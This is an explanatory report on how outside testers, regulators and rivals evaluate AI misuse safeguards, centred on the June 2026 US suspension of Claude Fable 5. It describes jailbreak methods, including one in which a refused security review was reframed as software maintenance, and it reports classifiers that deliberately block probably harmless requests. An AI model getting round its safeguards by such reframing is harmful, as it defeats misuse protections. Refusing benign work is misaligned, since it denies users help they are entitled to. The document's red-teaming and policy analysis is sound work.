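# Third-party misuse evaluations of AI models: how they are governed and how regulators and rivals use them

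## What a misuse evaluation tests, and who counts as a third party

A misuse evaluation tests whether a person could use an AI model to do serious harm. The main concerns are cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. They answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks for a user. Companies that sell access to these models add safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect misuse. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also limit who can open an account, monitor use after the fact, and run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards.

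### Capability tests and safeguard tests

In a capability test, evaluators take the safeguards off and measure what the model can do. In a safeguard test, they leave the safeguards on and measure what a determined user can still get the model to do. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, call the two versions "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation". Their pre-mitigation model is one the developer has trained to answer every request, however harmful.

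Anthropic's release of June 9, 2026 shows the difference because it offered one underlying model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5 has them on and is for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the release reports some results for Mythos 5, to show underlying ability, and others for Fable 5, to show what an ordinary user encounters. On tasks such as exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw), Mythos 5 scored far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect cyber requests and redirect them to Opus 4.8.

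A tester who saw only Fable 5 would badly underrate the model, while Mythos 5 alone would not show what the public can reach. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that evaluators confined to the commercial product cannot reliably find the limit of a model's abilities, because the guardrails hide it. The paper calls a dangerous ability that testers miss a false negative, and one they overestimate a false positive.

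The capability test comes first because its result determines whether the safeguards need testing. If it finds too little ability to worry about, the developer can argue that the model is safe without safeguards. Otherwise, the argument for release depends on the safeguards. Both tests aim to measure capability gain, also called uplift, which is what the model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. A jailbroken model that only repeats what a search engine or a free scanner would have found provides almost no uplift.

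### A safeguard test from start to finish

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out a five-step process for judging safeguards. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether all this is enough. Outsiders can gather the evidence themselves or check the developer's. Clymer and colleagues describe the evidence-gathering in more detail for a hypothetical developer, and the launch of Fable 5 provides some real numbers.

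A misuse evaluation begins by specifying who might attack and what they would be trying to do. UK AISI suggests taking a rule from the company's usage policy, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, and rewriting it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent those attacks, with the expected attackers named. The attacker in Clymer and colleagues' example is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if this person spends more than two weeks on it. A test built around that novice gives little assurance about a state weapons programme. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and finds that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

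Next, specialists in the threat write a list of forbidden tasks that covers the likely paths to harm. In cybersecurity this is awkward, since almost everything is dual use, meaning that defenders need it as well as attackers. The list that Anthropic published for Fable 5 in July 2026 sorts requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use: ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems. Anthropic means to block all of it.
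- High-risk dual use: authorised break-in testing, exploit development, and finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Anthropic means to block this too, until it has better ways of knowing who is asking.
- Low-risk dual use: scanning public systems, or finding flaws that other tools already find. The classifiers allow much of this and block a large fraction.
- Benign use: secure coding, debugging, installing patches. Any block here is an error.

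A tester who gets Fable 5 to write ransomware has therefore made an important finding, but getting it to debug a program is not a finding at all. Most arguments are about the middle two categories.

Then comes the attack budget. The attackers are a red team, a group of people with pay or some other incentive to get past the safeguards, and the budget is the time, number of attempts and access they have. Clymer and colleagues want a red team at least as skilled and as well equipped as the attackers it stands in for. Without an adversary the results can flatter the safeguards. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Anthropic said that Fable 5 blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade the safeguards. The outside red teams, with quite different budgets, did find some ways through:

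| Tester | Budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty (rewards for anyone who finds a flaw) | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one simpler task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, on Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | 20 hours | Failed to produce ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs, on Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
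| UK AISI, on the launch version of Fable 5 | About two days | A jailbreak for single questions within hours, later for multi-step actions; no complete long attack |

The results in these rows are not comparable enough to rank. Two of the firms attacked a weaker model fitted with Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic said that Trajectory Labs had tested an earlier version of those safeguards. UK AISI warned that its results were interim, came from a compressed testing window, and could not be used to measure relative robustness.

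A red team that keeps losing accounts to bans spends its limited time opening new ones and finds fewer vulnerabilities, which makes the results noisy. Clymer and colleagues propose letting the red team continue after each would-be ban and adding a time penalty to its score. The size of the penalty comes from a separate team whose only job is to get around the identity checks.

In this method, graders then score each answer from 0 (not helpful at all) to 1 (as helpful as the answer the unsafeguarded model would have given). A jailbreak that works but yields a vague or degraded answer can receive a score in between. The results give a curve for each red team member that relates hours spent on evasion to requests fulfilled.

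The last step is a report that somebody can act on. Clymer and colleagues feed the curves into an "uplift model". If a novice who works for *t* hours succeeds with probability *p*(*t*), and experts have estimated how many hours such people are willing to work, then averaging *p*(*t*) over those hours gives the chance that a typical attempt succeeds. An assistant without safeguards raises *p*(*t*) because it saves the attacker time, and safeguards lower it because evading them takes time. The developer compares the resulting risk with the risk in a world without the assistant, and releases the product only if the estimate stays under a threshold fixed beforehand. After release, the red team keeps testing, and the developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access before the estimate crosses the threshold. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this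 as one of several ways to get from a test result to a deployment decision. The Fable 5 results in the table give only hours, attempts and jailbreaks found, so readers must judge for themselves how much harm to expect.

### Classifiers, the safety margin and kinds of jailbreak

Classifiers provide much of the protection in these tests. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. According to SC Media, Fable 5's cyber classifiers work in two stages. The first checks the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) for signs of misuse, and a second classifier makes the final decision on anything the first flags.

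The terms "false positive" and "false negative" mean something different for classifiers than they do in capability testing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, and a false negative as a classifier missing content within it. A developer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026), Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls this band the safety margin and says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

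The safety margin also leads models to refuse harmless requests. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 turned down even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Developers can also change the safeguard setting after launch, so a test describes only the setting in use when it was run. In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifiers and reported that, in its own testing, about 85% of the biology-related diversions to a weaker model had disappeared.

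The margin is also the basis of Anthropic's account of how jailbreaks differ. Picture all requests on a line from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, with the blocking boundary set well over on the harmless side:

- A minor jailbreak crosses the boundary but lands in the safety margin, or sometimes in ambiguous territory just beyond it, and does not reach the core harmful behaviour.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour and little else. Anthropic rates these as typically low to moderate in severity, since the narrowness limits the attacker.
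- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a method that turns any question into a prompt the model will answer as fully as if it had no safeguards.

Anthropic had a strong interest in these categories when it published them. The US government had restricted both models on June 12 after learning of a reported jailbreak, and the company was arguing that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor. It has since drafted a five-level severity scale along similar lines. The categories are reasonable descriptions, but the developer decides where the margin ends, and that determines which category a finding falls into. A government that considers a task dangerous will not call a jailbreak minor just because the company classed the task as low-risk dual use.

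The term "universal" is also open to interpretation. Before launch, Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and other outside organisations had spent thousands of hours on the models without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). Yet UK AISI's jailbreak covered questions about both finding and exploiting software flaws, a fair part of what a cyber attacker would want to ask. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and UK AISI's results across companies are consistent with that. UKTN (2025) reported that the institute had found some form of bypass in every system it tested, although the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours.

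### First, second and third parties

Writers on AI policy usually sort testers by their distance from the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) distinguishes three groups. First parties are developers who test their own models, second parties are contractors who test for them, and third parties have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. According to the report, third parties are more numerous and diverse than any in-house team can be, and they have an independence that contractors lack. *FLARE-AI* (2026) treats the three groups as points on a spectrum.

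On this strict reading, a security firm that the developer pays is a second party. Companies and journalists tend to use "third party" more loosely, for any tester that is not part of the developer. The loose sense is more practical for describing the current field, provided that nobody takes "third party" to mean "independent", because testers vary a lot in how independent they are.

Government institutes test with public money. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) comes up most often. Besides testing Fable 5, it has tested biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it says this work uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's June models before release, though its part concerned the automation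 of AI research, not misuse. Security firms such as 10a Labs test models commercially.

Cloud hosts can also be testers. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and Amazon researchers wrote the jailbreak report that came to the US government's attention in June. Rival developers also test each other's products, at least informally. Anthropic ran the same tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and on Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to show that the Amazon finding gave attackers nothing new. It reported that both models could identify the same flaws. That result may be correct, but Anthropic ran the tests in its own defence, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat them.

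Finally, third parties include researchers who may not have been hired by anyone and who have the same access as any customer. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that the model's guardrails against cyberattacks failed almost immediately. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic disputed one researcher's public jailbreak claim, saying the demonstration had not bypassed the classifiers.

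The people who receive a result want different things from it and start with different information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how developers build and safeguard their systems, while developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. A developer wants to learn of weaknesses before attackers find them, and to have results that reassure customers and governments. A regulator wants early warning of a danger and evidence strong enough to justify acting on it. A cloud host presumably wants to know whether a model it sells is hazardous or might suddenly become unavailable. An investor wants an outside check on risks that the company has strong reason to play down. A rival wants to know how its own model compares, and may gain customers if the finding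 keeps a competitor's product off the market.

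## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop providing either model to foreign nationals without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The order followed a misuse finding by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Herrera and Nolan spoke to more than half a dozen people on the various sides, several of them anonymous. Much of the other public information comes from unnamed officials or from Anthropic, which wanted to resume selling the models.

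### Before the launch

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic concluded from pre-launch tests by the US government, UK AISI and private firms that the model's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model already on the market. The company also said it had warned at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. *Investor and Informant*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that Anthropic told the government about the planned launch several times and heard no objection.

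Parts of the government were already uneasy. In April Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to 12 partners under Project Glasswing, in which companies use the model to find and patch flaws in their own software. About 40 more US software companies then got access. The administration later approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

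Anthropic was also in an open dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in the year it had sought contract terms barring the military from using its models to control autonomous weapons or conduct domestic mass surveillance. In response, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

### What the Amazon researchers found

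Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, June 9, and Amazon's researchers had a bypass for Fable 5 by Thursday. The most detailed public description of their test is by Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to whom Anthropic showed the paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it did the work when they presented the job as ordinary software maintenance. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the patches.

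Anthropic's description in its June 30 post sounds slightly more serious. It said the bypass led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating how to exploit one. The two accounts may well describe the same code, since a common way to test a patch is to attempt the attack and check that it fails. This is a small example of the dual-use problem, and it explains how one side could describe the output as routine defence while the other saw the beginnings of an attack.

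Moussouris concluded that the paper contained no real guardrail bypass. She argued that defenders need a model that can fix a bug, explain the fix and write a test for it, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. Her reading deserves weight because she believed she was the only outside expert to have seen the paper, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic chose her to read the paper and gave her a copy. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

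Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same things. It reported that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also said that eight models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, had produced the same result as Fable 5 in the one exploit demonstration. If so, the demonstration showed almost no gain in capability over those models.

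The comparison is limited because Amazon's test used only flaws the researchers already knew about, which they had taken from public records or planted. Weaker models found those flaws too, so the demonstration gave an attacker nothing new, but this does not settle whether the same approach would have led Fable 5 to discover a serious unknown flaw, the ability that originally worried officials. Finding out would require trying the bypass on much harder targets, and neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" is therefore well supported as a description of what Amazon demonstrated, but less so as a claim about everything the technique could do.

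### How the finding reached the government

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass, according to Herrera and Nolan. The government seems to have learned of it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject on Thursday, June 11. Two sources familiar with Amazon said that Jassy mentioned the finding and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other labs, but the administration acted only against Anthropic's.

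It is unclear whether officials had asked Amazon to test the model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reports that a source told Politico the government had asked the company for feedback on it. Amazon said only that governments often seek its counsel on security risks and that it does not share the details, which neither confirms nor contradicts the source's account.

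Reports also differ on how many other companies were involved. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites a source who said Jassy was "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns that week. The aicentral newsletter says five or more other companies contacted officials on Thursday and Friday. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also gives the number five, but for companies that had found a workaround in Fable 5 while testing it. None of the three names the companies. The difference matters because six independent discoveries of a bypass would be much stronger evidence than one discovery plus concerns from five other companies.

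### The directive and the two accounts of it

After Jassy's warning, Bessent met urgently with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Digital Today's summary of Politico's reporting. The Politico article, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), describes a series of tense calls on Friday between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two sides disagree about almost everything in those calls.

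David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI czar, made the fullest public statement for the administration in a post. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) and *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) both describe it. Unnamed officials gave further details to Fox Business and Politico, and We Got This Covered and IAPP relayed some of the details given to Politico. Anthropic's version comes from its June 12 statement and from people close to the company.

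| Point in dispute | Administration | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching Amodei | He took the call after about an hour and a quarter; an official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| Time to respond | Officials begged the company for hours to work with them | The first call brought no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes |
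| The request itself | Amodei said the risk was not serious and refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |
| The danger | The bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | The bypass revealed a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models also find |
| The evidence | The NSA had verified Amazon's findings | The government offered only verbal evidence |

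These accounts can be partly reconciled. Anthropic's statement, published the same evening, makes clear that the company thought the finding too small to justify a recall. Officials who had asked for a repair or a withdrawal could easily have taken that argument as a refusal. A real repair also needed time, because Anthropic had to train a new classifier to block the technique, which it did over the following two weeks. If the deadline really was 90 minutes, withdrawing the model was probably the only way to meet it.

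Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and did not claim that Amazon had made it up. The dispute was over how useful the bypass was to an attacker. The NSA's reported verification is less conclusive than officials suggested, because "verified" could mean that the agency had examined the bypass's usefulness or only that it had reproduced Amazon's result.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. It required the company to get a licence before making the Mythos or Fable models available to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person, according to text that NewsTimes (2026) quoted from Bloomberg. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by 10 p.m. Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard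 would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

The next day, Albergotti reported a second explanation for the order. One person familiar with the matter told him that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had never raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls, and the company pointed out that it prohibits use of its products from within China. Financial Express later wrote that the group was suspected of using Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's report concerned access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic supplied only to selected organisations, and this would not have required a Fable 5 jailbreak. The story may be connected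 to the dispute over the South Korean firm, though none of the reports establishes this. SK Telecom, which some news accounts identified as that firm, said there was no basis for linking it with China.

Others suspected that the order came from a grudge over Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks said they were wrong, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were driving the decision, given the administration's record of weakening other export controls. But the order also had support outside the president's party. The law firm Steptoe noted that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

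### The legal basis, and why it turned on nationality

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that normally comes before a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observes that BIS had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters dealt with specific counterparties, whereas this one covered every foreign national.

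The letter rested on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in countries of concern such as China and Russia.

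Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's stated concern was diversion, meaning that the models could end up with foreign military intelligence. The letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the concern. The jailbreak, which dominated the public argument, is only indirectly related to diversion. It matters legally if it would let a foreign intelligence service obtain capabilities from Fable 5 that the safeguards were supposed to block.

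Nationality mattered because of the "deemed export" rule in US export law. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, so a French engineer in California counts much as a customer in Paris would. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. Lutnick's letter applied this rule to a service with an enormous number of users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check their citizenship, so it could comply immediately only by shutting out everyone. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

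Most of the legal criticism concerns the underlying assumption that using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights (the numbers someone would need to run a copy) stay on the provider's servers. BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export when no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January and which would give BIS authority over remote access. There would be little reason for such a bill if BIS already had that authority.

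Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers one of Commerce's possible replies, that access amounts to a slow release of the technology because it allows distillation. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the essay notes that export rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The essay argues that distillation is similarly indirect, so the possibility of it should not make ordinary use of a chatbot count as a release either.

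Rozenshtein suggests that the regulations might instead cover some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, because they define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. The government could then argue that it had to block all foreign access because Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers. This theory best connects the Amazon finding to export law, and it depends on the factual question the two sides disputed. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention individual outputs.

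In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless defends the order on practical grounds. If officials thought a jailbreak could release dangerous capabilities to foreigners, the cautious course was to stop the export first and settle the technical merits afterwards. Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least facially plausible on June 15, but he was writing a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Mayer Brown, which had access to the grounds cited, accepted that the risk from foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but found no precedent for answering it with a licence requirement that covered every foreign person regardless of country. That criticism seems stronger, because a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries is an odd basis for excluding British and Canadian researchers.

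### Notice and appeal

Anthropic had very little notice of the order. People close to the company said the government had given no earlier sign that it saw the export of Fable 5 as a security threat, although Anthropic did know about Amazon's finding. The formal route to restoring access was to apply for individual licences. This was nearly useless for a consumer product, because Anthropic would have needed licences for all its affected foreign users.

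On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which technical evaluations the decision was based on and who had carried them out. They also asked whether Commerce had held all models to the same standard, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would lead the department to lift the restriction. Another question was whether Commerce had followed the requirements for interagency review and public notice in the statute that Lutnick's letter cited. The members requested answers by June 26.

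Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, brought the first legal challenge. It sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's statutory authority. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Legion invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political significance. Commerce withdrew the directive a week after the suit, which removed the immediate need for an injunction but left the question of authority unresolved.

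### Talks and the new classifier

Anthropic and U.S. officials negotiated over ending the suspension. On Saturday, June 13, Lutnick and Cairncross spoke with Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. According to press accounts at the time, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer can currently provide. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse.

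Dozens of security professionals, led by Alex Stamos, added to the pressure by signing an open letter. It argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". On June 18 Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way of judging when a jailbreak is dangerous.

Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick cited "significant progress" and waived the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. The waiver also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Lutnick could approve its users one organisation at a time. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safety depended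 on the safeguards in dispute. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI was therefore launching under a similar arrangement, although it had not received a directive.

Anthropic's repair for Fable 5 was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company said that the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, but Anthropic's post is less precise. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it had made or how the classifier performs against variations on the technique, which a determined attacker would presumably try.

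Anthropic admitted that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many. Users had complained about excessive blocking even before the change, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. In July Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders while bugs accumulate.

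The repair seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own argument. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that Anthropic said could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the new classifier prevents very little harm and makes the product less useful to defenders. The repair would be much more valuable if the bypass could have reached abilities that only Fable 5 has, but Anthropic denied that the bypass had exposed any.

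Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public has only Anthropic's account of this verdict, without test results. Taken at face value, the verdict is awkward for the government, because the Commerce Department had suspended a model whose original safeguards its own specialists later judged to be extraordinarily strong. But CAISI may have meant that they were strong by industry standards, which would be compatible with a worrying gap. Only a published evaluation could show which reading is right.

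### The terms of the return

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he based the decision on a new evaluation of diversion risks and on commitments from Anthropic. The company agreed to search for security risks and tell the government about them, to help officials draw up procedures for releasing its present and later models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Anthropic publicly promised government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint work. It also began drafting a shared severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon and other companies.

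Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, while Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations. Bove (2026) called the return a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" suggests that the release needed government permission, although the June 2 executive order on AI security had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance of models.

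Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls in the George W. Bush administration, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that it illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". On July 23, Rasser wrote that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. He also objected that the government had acted on a competitor's private report without a public written record of its reasons. In the June 30 letter, Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments or circumstances change.

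## The case for taking reports from anyone, including cloud hosts and rivals

Amazon hosts Anthropic's models, invests in the company and builds its own models. Some people argue that none of this was a reason to discount Amazon's warning about Fable 5, and that developers and regulators should accept findings from anyone skilled enough to produce them, including competitors. They disagree about who should be told first. US officials and Amazon have defended taking warnings straight to the government, while a group of academic researchers wants legal protection for outside testers, who would normally tell the developer first.

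### Why the reporter's identity may not matter much

A jailbreak report is fairly easy to check because the developer can run the reported method on its own model and look at the output. A rival may want a competitor's safeguards to fail, but that doesn't affect whether they do. In June, Anthropic argued at length about how much Amazon's bypass would help an attacker, but it did not deny that the bypass worked.

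This argument is weaker for severity. A reporter chooses which tasks to try and which results to show, and a competitor could omit that its own model does the same thing. The natural reply is that someone else should repeat the test and compare models, which is possible only if the report is submitted.

Excluding testers with a commercial interest would exclude a lot of expertise, including the security teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The tests of Fable 5 give some reason to think that a large number of volunteers could not easily replace this expertise, since UK AISI's specialists quickly found a broader jailbreak than the volunteers in a large public bounty did. The conditions differed too much for a proper comparison, but the volunteers clearly did not find everything.

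Volunteers are still useful because they try things that specialists do not. Bommasani and colleagues note that the people a developer employs often differ from those its products could harm most. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders' own methods can expose a developer's blind spots and badly chosen danger thresholds. They also note that invited testers get little time. UK AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

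Much of the searching therefore happens after release, when attackers have the same access as everyone else. Amazon's researchers had their bypass two days after Fable 5 launched. A criminal group with similar skills could have found it just as quickly and would have told nobody. On this view, a rule that discourages willing reporters mostly helps attackers.

### Warning the government directly

David Sacks, the presidential adviser who gave the administration's account of the suspension, described the source of the warning as "a highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" in a post quoted by the Miami Herald. By this description, Amazon is more believable because it is close to Anthropic. As an investor and host, it loses money when the product goes offline, so it has some reason not to raise a false alarm. But Amazon also develops competing models, which is a reason to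 trust its warning less.

Amazon said governments are interested in its advice because it is a leading cloud provider with many public and private customers, according to Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*. A cloud host may have to defend its customers against attacks that a jailbroken model makes easier, even when the host sells that model itself.

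Warning a government directly has two further advantages. The government can alert banks, utilities and its own agencies while the developer is still working on a repair, and it may know from intelligence whether anyone is already using the technique. The government also has no product to protect. If only the developer knows about a flaw, it can decide that the flaw is minor, and nobody outside can disagree. Private reports to developers sometimes don't lead to a fix. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a research team that told several companies about a weakness in their commercial language models. The team got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

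Sacks also presented the export control as temporary. He said the administration hoped Anthropic would repair the safeguard, after which it would lift the control and Fable could return to general release. This is roughly what happened, although the process took more than two weeks and every user lost access in the meantime.

### Protected testing for outsiders

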